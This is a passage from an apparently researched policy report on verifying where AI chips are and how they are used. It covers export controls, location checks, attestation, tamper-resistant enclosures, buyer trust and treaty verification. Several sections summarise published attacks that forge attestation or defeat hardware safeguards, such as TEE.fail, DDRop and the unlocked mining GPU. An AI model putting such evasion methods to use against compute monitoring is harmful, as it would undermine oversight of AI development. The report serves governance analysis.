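At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that NVIDIA had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but he insisted that his statements had been truthful (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). The hearing did not settle how well tracking works, but Huang's admission that smuggling exists makes it harder to argue that the existing safeguards are enough.

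Other opponents accept that companies could add location checks but worry about side effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the checks could give attackers a new way into the chips. Foreign buyers have a related fear of back doors.

Foster plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would go further than the current bill. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect. This would be closer to the licensing schemes described earlier than to the Chip Security Act, which only provides information.

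### Why the remote-access rule depends on the user

At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even perfect location checks would not have detected this, because the chips did not have to enter China.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Martin reports that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". NVIDIA says it is applying the new rules worldwide.

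The rule therefore depends on who uses a chip as well as where the chip is. Suppose a Malaysian provider rents 3,000 GPUs to a local company for 30 days. The billing records would show about 2.2 million chip-hours, a good measure of how much computing the customer received. But the provider couldn't tell from the bill or the GPUs whether the customer is a front for a company in Shenzhen. It has to investigate who owns the customer and who will really use the computing.

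If the local company sold its business to a Chinese buyer halfway through the month, the legal position could change completely, even though the hardware had not moved and every location check gave the same result as before. Providers therefore need to repeat their customer checks during a contract, not just before it starts.

These checks place a burden on honest customers. Rudometkin told Martin that his Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported additional safeguards but worried about treating a whole region as suspect. But the rule could have a large effect on Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access completely.

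The rule may need a stronger legal basis. NVIDIA supports efforts in Congress to write its authority into law, and McGuire said that the defence bill would require Commerce to license remote access. If the bill passes, a future administration would find it harder to abandon the policy in the way the Trump administration abandoned the cloud-reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110.

### Location, identity or workload?

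The checks measure different things. For example, "identity" can mean the chip's identity or its user's, and a check that establishes one may reveal nothing about the other.

| Check | Status in early December 2026 | Location | Identity | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackers in shipments | Used for some suspicious shipments | Yes, while the tracker stays with the goods | Identifies a shipment, not each chip | No |
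| NVIDIA's site visits | In use | Yes, on the day of the visit | The chip, if the visitor checks serial numbers | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and due to become compulsory for foreign neoclouds | Yes, approximately | The chip, but not the user | Reads health and performance data, but NVIDIA's stated aim for audits is to check identity and location |
| Remote-access rule | Required by US regulation | The country of the data centre | The user | Only how much computing Chinese companies receive |
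| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Yes | The chip and possibly the user, if Commerce keeps a register | No |

Fleet Intelligence comes closest to monitoring workloads, because the health and performance data it collects may overlap with the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. NVIDIA has not announced any plan to use the data to detect training, and many customers would probably object to that use. A foreign data centre that kept all its chips in place and served only permitted customers could therefore pass every check in the table, whatever model it was training.

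## Can the hardware resist an owner who wants to defeat it?

Signed reports and timed location checks both depend on hardware that usually sits in a building the operator controls. Today's hardware can give useful evidence about a cloud tenant or a company that fears exposure, but it cannot yet withstand a skilled owner who is willing to open the server. In September 2026, researchers showed that $159 of parts was enough to forge the kind of report that NVIDIA's confidential computing partly relies on.

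### An opponent who owns the chip

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. A chip that reports on its own use has to be secure against its owner. The owner may have the chip for years, and can cut the power, open the server, attach instruments or practise on spare chips. The verifier may never learn of the failed attempts, even if there are many. O'Gara and colleagues add that defeating the chip's protections could bring large economic or military advantages, so an opponent might spend far more on it than a thief would on breaking into a bank card.

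Much of the research concerns bank cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and contains several pieces of silicon joined in one package, and O'Gara and colleagues found that nobody had tested the usual protections extensively on such chips. The microscopes and ion-beam machines that can examine or alter a chip are getting cheaper. Smaller circuits make attacks harder to carry out, but also harder for an inspector to find.

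### A company, a smuggling network and a state

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" means little until someone specifies the opponent. The table follows Ansari's three categories.

| Opponent | Likely approach | Protection thought adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Company within reach of a regulator | Changes firmware or disguises its jobs | Signed firmware, attestation and existing counters, backed by the law |
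| Smuggling network or other well-funded group | Attacks selected chips physically, in places no inspector visits | Sealed enclosures or many redundant security blocks, which AI chips do not yet have |
| State | Uses specialist laboratories, or plants a back door during design or manufacture | Tamper evidence, with inspections, a chip register and close examination of sample chips |

Against a company or a smuggling network, the aim is to make cheating cost more than complying. Ansari doesn't think this is realistic against a state, and asks only that cheating leave evidence.

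The number of chips matters as much as the opponent's skill. Petrie designed the security blocks described earlier to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret non-state project with $1 billion to spend. That is $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100, so money alone would not stop such a project, but the time required might. If a specialist laboratory needed a full day to defeat each chip, ten laboratories would take nearly three years to defeat 10,000. Ansari therefore thinks that even a state would find laboratory attacks impractical on a large scale, and that a back door inserted at the factory is the more serious danger because it could affect every chip in a production run.

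This reasoning fails if the modification is quick and cheap. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) describes an engineer who unlocked ten times the advertised memory on a discontinued NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card, which contains the same processor as the A100. *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* (Ernicke) reports that she recovered the full 80 gigabytes on nine of the ten cards she examined and also activated extra computing units. NVIDIA did not limit the card in order to govern AI, so the case is weak evidence about chips designed to resist their owners. But schemes that would slow an unlicensed chip could have the same weakness, since the full capability would still be there for someone to unlock.

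Such work can also be done on a large scale. O'Gara and colleagues mention 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted gaming cards for use in AI data centres.

### Four conditions for a believable report

Suppose a chip reports that it performed 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in September, all of it inference. The verifier can trust the report only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What a cheat could do if it fails |
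|---|---|
| The signing key is secret | Use another computer to sign any report it likes in the chip's name |
| The firmware is genuine | Make the real chip sign a false count |
| The sensor reads the real chip | Present true readings from an idle chip while a different one does the work |
| The report is fresh | Send August's report again in September |

A stolen key does the most damage, because the thief can forge the firmware measurements and the count, and can answer a fresh challenge. If only the firmware is fake, the verifier can still identify the chip, and an update might fix the problem.

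A verifier can easily overlook whether an attestation report comes from the machine doing the work. The PAL\*M paper (2026) describes a design for proving facts about AI models that assumes the H100's hardware is trustworthy and does not cover physically swapped GPUs. Software attacks can also break the link between the report and the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could redirect a customer to a compromised machine even though the customer had checked a genuine report from a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. An operator might similarly show a verifier a legitimate machine while running the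 job on another.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's attestation also relies on a report from the machine's Intel or AMD processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after both reports pass. A weakness in the Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine the whole arrangement.

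In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers that required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers extracted the processors' secret signing keys, which let them run AI work outside the protected area and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. Two similar attacks a few weeks earlier had worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

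The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its product was not meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer to another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, including fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and the Xeon 6, and also treats such attacks as out of scope. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to guard against.

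De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) later described a still cheaper attack in *DDRop*. With $159 of parts, they built a device that someone could install in a server during one brief visit. It interfered with protected software on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, the researchers also made their own program pass attestation as a different, trusted one. They trace the weakness to the memory encryption's design, which keeps data secret but does not guarantee that it is up to date. The random number in an attestation request does not solve this problem, because a newly signed report can still describe the wrong software.

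The $159 excludes research and labour, but later attackers would not have to repeat the research. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If each needed one device, the parts would cost about $200,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the GPUs. Secrecy would probably be a bigger problem than money, since the operator would need technicians to install the devices and keep quiet about them. Still, an ordinary company could afford the attack, so Ansari's assumption that companies will mostly confine themselves to software now depends on their fear of the consequences.

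Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that worked every time. It let a dishonest cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports.

All these attacks targeted the CPU's part of the system, and none extracted the identity key from an NVIDIA GPU. A location check might therefore still work if the GPU itself signs the timed reply. But the attacks would make a report on what software the machine ran unreliable, because that evidence comes largely from the CPU. For now, a verifier who needs such a report from a hostile owner would also have to control physical access to the servers.

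### Sealed enclosures

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four properties that people often confuse. A tamper-proof design withstands every relevant opponent, while a tamper-resistant one is too expensive for some of them to defeat. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector quickly see that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-respondent design reacts to interference automatically, for example by deleting its keys.

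The sealed enclosure in the flexHEG proposal, described earlier, would both resist tampering and respond to it. Petrie and colleagues propose that it erase the secrets on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor as soon as it detects interference, so that the chip could no longer sign a believable report. The enclosure could optionally also disable the accelerator permanently.

Commercial devices for storing cryptographic keys already erase themselves in this way, but they produce little heat. An enclosure for AI chips must let hundreds of watts of heat escape without giving an attacker a way in. It must also protect the chip during shipping, when there is no mains power for its sensors. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries, or an enclosure whose own tiny manufacturing variations generate the key. Damaging that enclosure would change the key, so the stored secrets would be protected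 even with the power off.

False alarms could be expensive. If each enclosure raised one every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 enclosures would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the annual loss would be $30 million. Erasing a key is a milder response, but someone would still have to check the chip and issue a new key. The seals would also hinder ordinary repairs.

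In 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible, but accepted that early versions might be less secure and that a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach. O'Gara and colleagues propose testing protections on reprogrammable chips first, because work on real accelerators may need their designers' cooperation.

### Redundancy and open designs

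To defeat Petrie's security blocks, an attacker would have to succeed thousands of times on every chip, whereas in ordinary computer security one success is enough. The main version of the design also stores no secret on the chip, since a block needs only a public key to check a licence. Attestation lacks this advantage, because a chip that signs reports must hold a private key.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. That may be right, but the blocks could be made larger. At three times the size, 10,000 of them would take up only about 1.5% of an H100. The design effort and extra power may be a greater burden than the area.

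A flaw shared by every block is a more serious danger, because it would cancel the benefit of having thousands of them. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs in each chip, including some that use no random numbers and some that use no cryptography. As far as published work shows, no one has built an AI accelerator with such blocks.

Neither enclosures nor redundancy would reassure a government that suspected the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues want open designs for the security features, which experts from both sides could examine before chip makers adopted them. Open designs already exist for the small processor on which a chip's security depends, and Ansari names OpenTitan and Caliptra as candidates. Reviewers would also have to know that the factory followed the design. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If every chip had a back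 door, examining one chip would be enough, provided the examiners recognised the back door. But Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem.

### Is it enough for tampering to leave a trace?

Ansari's case for tamper evidence is based on a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency combines records of a state's nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, so that a state that cheats runs a serious risk of discovery. It cannot physically stop a state from misusing the material, and it has no switch to disable a reactor. A chip that a state can break into, but not without leaving marks, would fit into such a system.

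The standard is also much easier to meet than perfect protection, because inspectors need to check only a sample of chips and the seals can be imperfect. By the sampling formula given earlier, 300 random inspections would probably expose a state that had tampered with 1% of its chips. If inspectors recognised only half the tampered chips they examined, they would need about 600 inspections for the same chance.

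Those inspections would need to check a seal around the whole server, or at least around every part that contributes to the attestation report. The devices used in TEE.fail and DDRop sit outside the processors, so even a perfect seal on the GPU would not reveal them.

Inspectors could also discover tampering too late. With annual inspections, a state could break its seals the day after the inspectors left and complete a 100-day training run long before they returned. To catch such a run before it finished, inspectors would need to visit more than once every 100 days or have remote equipment that alerted them as soon as a seal broke.

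Refusing access does not necessarily defeat the system. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation. That gives a treaty partner a reason to allow access, but only if other governments are willing to act.

The comparison does not hold for smuggled chips, because an inspector is unlikely to see the seals. An enclosure that erased its key would stop the chip from reporting, but smuggled chips can be expected not to report anyway, and the chip would still compute. The hardware therefore has to prevent smugglers from using the chip as well as record tampering, either through licences that expire or by disabling the chip when someone breaks in. Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard for a treaty or a domestic regulator with a right of entry, but it is too weak for export controls once the chips have disappeared.

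### Millions of chips without these features

A firmware update could make chips already in use answer location checks or sign their counter readings. Petrie earlier estimated that licensing could follow within a year on chips with suitable security features. But an update could not add an enclosure, a sensor to detect interference or thousands of new circuits. Petrie proposed the security blocks partly because a firmware lock might have a single weak point that a physical attack could reach. Smugglers also have no reason to install an update that makes their chips easier to control.

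Firmware is still worth having for companies that want to stay on good terms with the manufacturer and the regulator. For stronger protection, O'Gara and colleagues suggest enclosures around whole servers or racks, which would avoid redesigning the chip. These enclosures would also cover the parts that the recent attacks exploited. Baker and colleagues list suitable server enclosures among the equipment that engineers have yet to develop.

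Building protection into new chips would take longer. By the CNAS estimate given earlier, if chip makers started at the end of 2026, the first protected chips would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. They would take about four more years to become widespread. The estimate assumes that the leading chip makers take part, which no law yet requires.

The older chips would stay in use in the meantime. Suppose 10 million were in use when the first protected ones went on sale, and the total number of chips in use then doubled every year for four years. The old chips would make up only about 6% of the 160 million in use, but they would be enough for more than 300 simultaneous training runs of 29,000 chips each, the size of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in the earlier example.

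Many chips would have worn out or gone out of use by then, since O'Gara and colleagues assume they last around three years. They see this turnover as an advantage because each generation lets designers fix known flaws and forces attackers to start again. But an owner who wanted to avoid monitoring would have a good reason to keep old chips running.

### Chips made outside American influence

Hardware requirements are practical largely because so few companies make advanced chips. Ansari names TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as the only producers of the most advanced processors in 2023. A rule imposed on them by the US government and its allies would have covered nearly every frontier AI chip. Even with so few manufacturers, the task is becoming more complicated, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started their own chip projects, and a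 mechanism built for NVIDIA's products might not suit theirs.

China is the larger problem. The assessments that Ansari reviews differ on how far behind it is. One places Chinese manufacturing generations behind in important areas, while another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry. In that case, stricter controls could make the United States lose its influence over the hardware sooner.

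How much this matters depends on the purpose of the checks. Export controls apply to American technology, so a mechanism that tracked every exported NVIDIA chip would still help enforce them even if China made its own chips. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would accomplish little if its checks covered only one country's chips. For such a treaty to work, China would have to build comparable features into its chips, and American experts would need to inspect those designs as closely as Chinese experts inspected NVIDIA's.

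Ansari warns that developing and deploying secure chips may take about as long as a few companies' dominance of production lasts. If Chinese factories can supply very large clusters by the early 2030s, secure American chips could become common just as they stop being enough for a treaty. An agreement reached before both countries had secure chips would have to rely mainly on inspectors and off-chip instruments.

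## Why would chip buyers and rival governments accept these mechanisms?

A seal that stops an owner from altering a chip also stops the owner from checking what is inside it, so better protection can make buyers more suspicious. They may worry that the mechanism could leak confidential information, such as a model's weights or the date a large training run began. They may also worry that an outsider could use it to disable the chip or spy on them, or that its operator could abuse it or later use it for a purpose they never accepted.

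### Which worries apply to which mechanism?

| Mechanism | Leaks of confidential work | Disabling or spying on the chip | Abuse or a change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed, signed replies | Only the chip's rough location and whether it is online | Not through the reply itself | A location record could become grounds for shutting chips down |
| Telemetry | Power readings can show when a company is training | Cannot disable the chip if the software only reads | Readings meant for maintenance can also classify workloads |
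| Signed compute totals | When a very large run began | No | A total could become the basis for a quota |
| Network taps and power probes | Serious if they record more than both sides agreed | Spying is possible, but a passive instrument cannot stop the chip | The verifier could record in finer detail |
| Re-running declared work | Serious, because the checking computer needs the model and data | No control over the original chips | The verifier could try to copy the model |
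| Operating licences | Very little | Refusing a renewal stops the chip | The licensing authority could withhold renewals in an unrelated dispute |

A mechanism that reveals very little can still give an outsider a lot of control. Petrie's security blocks would send the licensing authority only random numbers, which reveal nothing about the customer's work, but the authority could stop the chip. Telemetry reveals more but gives the outsider less control. A company with a secret model might therefore prefer licences, while a government that runs its hospitals on American chips might prefer telemetry.

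The third worry applies to every row, and engineering does least to relieve it. The 2024 IAPS study that recommended location checks also suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips they found in restricted places. The first version of the Chip Security Act moved in that direction. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that under that version the government would have studied additional features, including some that slow a chip down, and could have required them within two years.

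The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, states in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip. This is weaker than a ban, and a buyer planning to keep its chips for five years has to consider what a later administration might add. The group also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion, but Huizenga's June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department keep its own register.

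### The H20 dispute

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked and turned off remotely. The Trump administration had lifted a restriction on selling the chips a few weeks earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator relied heavily on the debate in Washington. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down. The claim about location had some basis, because NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can sign a statement of their identity, which is most of what a timed location check needs. That does not mean anyone was locating the H20. CNAS had also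 written in 2024 that much of the technology for governing chips was already in commercial products, which a suspicious reader could take as an admission that remote control was possible.

In August, NVIDIA responded with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that no chip of its ever should. It called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA defended optional software that customers control, such as tools for diagnosing faults.

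The denial could not settle the matter, because the Chinese regulator had no accepted way to confirm that a closed chip lacked a hidden function. Later events also showed little trust. The United States licensed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the equivalent shipments to American users, and sellers had to identify who would use the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access. The institute doubted that anyone could reliably verify how buyers inside China used the chips.

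China then imposed its own limits. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than Tavenner's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in the previous two years.

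The Chinese government is clearly willing to turn away American chips that its companies could buy legally, but it is much less clear that fear of tracking is the reason. AsiaOne attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology, and a policy of self-reliance would have the same effect even if everyone trusted the chips. Chinese technology companies still wanted the H200s, so the alleged back doors do not seem to have outweighed their need for computing power.

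### Is a location check a new way in for attackers?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that a compulsory location check would be a security risk for the United States and its allies, which use the same chips that NVIDIA exports. A hacker who found a flaw in the check might learn where a military computer was, or disrupt it. Old chips could keep the flaw for years after the designers had fixed it in new ones.

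Both the Center and NVIDIA cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access feature in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check has nothing in common with this. The check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, using attestation features the chip already has. The software would run separately from the customer's work and could not read it or slow it down.

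This reply is right about the timed exchange itself. Neither the server's random number nor the chip's signature contains a command or any of the customer's data. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its timings, or learn which chips were replying and roughly where they were, but could not stop a chip. If every landmark server failed at once, the chips would keep working.

The software around the exchange is harder to defend. A program on the host computer has to receive the challenge and pass it to the accelerator, and any program that accepts messages from a network can have flaws. This adds little risk for a cloud company whose machines are already online, but more for an isolated data centre that would have to open a connection. The Chip Security Act would let such a site use audits instead.

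Firmware raises a larger problem, because whoever can sign an update can change what the chip does or stop it from working at all. NVIDIA already has that power over every GPU it sells, so a location requirement would not create it. But a foreign buyer that trusts NVIDIA with this power may still distrust a law that lets the US government tell NVIDIA what to install.

The supporters' reply also contains a conflict between owner control and enforcement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the chip's owner would control the software, and quotes NVIDIA's view that software of this kind is not a back door. But if the owner can switch the software off, so can a smuggler, and if a law or sales contract forbids switching it off, it is no longer optional in the sense that NVIDIA defended in 2025. NVIDIA has already moved away from that position by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for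 foreign neoclouds. The owner would still control the chip's work and could refuse to answer, but might then face an inspection or be denied future chip sales.

This reassurance does not apply to operating licences, which are designed to allow chips to be stopped. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law extends its objection to the licensing schemes that RAND and CNAS described in 2024, where it is much stronger. An attacker who disabled the licensing authority could eventually stop every chip that depended on it, some of which might be running medical or safety systems.

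### Who should hold the keys and run the servers?

A location check uses a private key that never leaves the chip, so the people who run the servers that perform it need no secrets, though they do have to measure honestly and protect the records. The dangerous keys are those that sign firmware and, in a licensing scheme, licences.

The chip maker is the most convenient choice to run the servers because it issues the chips' certificates, knows its customers and, in NVIDIA's case, already runs a location service. But it loses money when it reports a valuable customer, and the Megaspeed affair shows that this conflict of interest can be a problem even without bad faith. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that NVIDIA was looking into media reports that suggested otherwise. He also conceded that "no company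 alone can stop smuggling".

Hendrix records that, at the same hearing, the committee's chairman asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". By then NVIDIA had announced a new chief compliance officer, who it says will report to both the chief executive and the board. That may improve its internal checks, but the officer will still work for the company whose customers are under suspicion.

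A government operator has no sales to lose and can punish false answers. But foreign buyers would probably trust it less than any other operator, because it could share the records with its intelligence services or use them for other purposes.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which would avoid the chip maker's conflict of interest. This looks like the best available arrangement for enforcing export controls, but it leaves two problems. First, the third party would not hold the firmware key, so NVIDIA would have as much power over the chips as before. Second, the third party would be independent of NVIDIA but not of the US government, because an American agency would certify it. A buyer in Malaysia may care more about independence from the US government. To address this, the buyer's own government could run some landmark servers too. A chip can respond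 to several verifiers, so the buyer would have separate measurements to dispute a false accusation.

Licences need stronger safeguards, because whoever holds the signing key can stop the chips. Petrie's proposal to require several signatures helps, but who has the power depends on how many signatures are required and who can sign. If five organisations can sign and all five must agree, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing. If three signatures are enough, one dishonest member can neither issue a licence nor block one. But if the United States and China each controlled two members, the fifth would decide every dispute between them.

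### Would buyers switch to other chips?

CSIS warns that compulsory tracking could drive customers to suppliers that seem more neutral. It compares AI chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly because they feared American control through its software. CSIS adds that earlier export controls helped Beijing justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, and it expects Beijing to use tracking rules the same way.

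The F-35 is suggestive but weak evidence, because rising costs and a wish for strategic independence also influenced those governments. Nobody can say how many orders the software alone would have lost. The Chinese evidence is weak for a similar reason. Beijing was supporting its own chip designers before Congress considered tracking, and it held back the H200s while the Chip Security Act was still a bill. A tracking law would reinforce a policy that was already well under way.

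Outside China, buyers stick with American chips mainly because they lack alternatives. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind American companies in quality and scale, though it mentioned reports that China planned to triple its output of AI chips the following year. James describes Chinese chips taking over their home market by August 2026. But supplying other countries as well would be harder, and a government that fears American access to its chips may not feel safer if China has that access instead.

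Cost is unlikely to have much effect on whether buyers and governments accept these mechanisms. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Across a million exported chips, even the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year, against a purchase price of around $30,000. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law predicts extra components, higher power use and slower chips. This is plausible for sealed enclosures or compute meters, but seems implausible for a location check that needs about 20 short replies from time to time.

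Supporters of tracking think it could increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government that cannot track chips must either tolerate smuggling or restrict whole regions, which sends customers to China. This argument has become more persuasive since November 2026, when companies began to need a licence to export advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia. A Malaysian buyer can no longer simply choose an untracked American chip over a tracked one, and the alternative to tracking may be a long wait.

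CSIS proposes making that bargain voluntary. Companies that agreed to checks would get American technology under simpler rules, and only persistent offenders would face penalties. It also wants the US standards agency, NIST, to test whether the technology works before Congress makes any of it compulsory. Smugglers would not volunteer, but if most honest buyers did, investigators would have fewer companies to examine. A voluntary scheme would probably drive away fewer customers than a universal requirement, but its coverage would be weaker.

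### How could rival states trust the same device?

A company may accept checks in exchange for easier access to chips, but a rival state needs a different reason, usually that it can check the other side as well. Towards the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Harack, Trager and colleagues use this example in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, to argue that better verification gives governments more agreements to choose from.

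They also describe the main obstacle, which they call the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but doing so may make it less secure. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also learn what the army uses the data centre for.

Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions do not depend on favourable conditions. They assume that training across many small sites works almost as well as training at a single site, that developers rapidly learn to get more from the same computing, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect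 only limited verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons.

Under one proposed scheme, states would install single-purpose verification devices in their data centres. They would also build a data centre, verified by both sides, where programs could check sensitive material without revealing it. Modern accelerators are enormously complex and run closed firmware, but a device that only hashes network traffic might be simple enough for engineers from both countries to review completely. It could also use older, larger circuits, which are easier to inspect and which more countries can make.

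Combining ideas from several proposals, the two sides could proceed roughly as follows:

1. They agree on an open design, and engineers from both countries review its circuits and code.
2. A factory makes more devices than the data centres need, without knowing which ones inspectors will open.
3. Each side picks some devices at random, takes them apart and compares them with the design.
4. Each side compiles the agreed code for itself and checks that the installed version has the same hash.
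5. Both sides watch the installation and put their own seals on the devices.

The third step uses the sampling formula from the earlier discussion of chip inspections. If 5% of a large batch had a back door, opening 50 devices would miss every altered one about 8% of the time, and opening 100 would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Inspectors destroy the devices they open, which is another reason to prefer a device cheaper than a $30,000 accelerator. Random selection does not protect against flaws in the design that both sides approved or against tampering after installation. Design flaws require a better review, and tampering requires seals and return visits.

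Letting the verifier bring its own equipment would be quicker, but it would mostly replace the verifier's fear of a rigged device with the host's fear of a foreign government's electronics in one of its most sensitive buildings. The host might accept this if it controlled everything that left the room, as in Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster, or received an identical copy of everything sent to the verifier, as in Cankaya and colleagues' network tap. It would also have to understand what it was letting out, so a plain "pass" or "fail" is much easier to accept than a long encrypted message, which could contain anything.

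The shared data centre raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The verifier would worry about secret access to the machines if they were in the inspected country, while putting them in the verifier's country would require the inspected state to send its models to a rival. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral site, which would deny both sides the advantage of hosting but still require both to send secrets abroad. They also recommend introducing verification gradually and keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government could then let inspectors into a commercial data centre first and see how the equipment and the inspectors behaved before deciding whether to admit them anywhere more secret.
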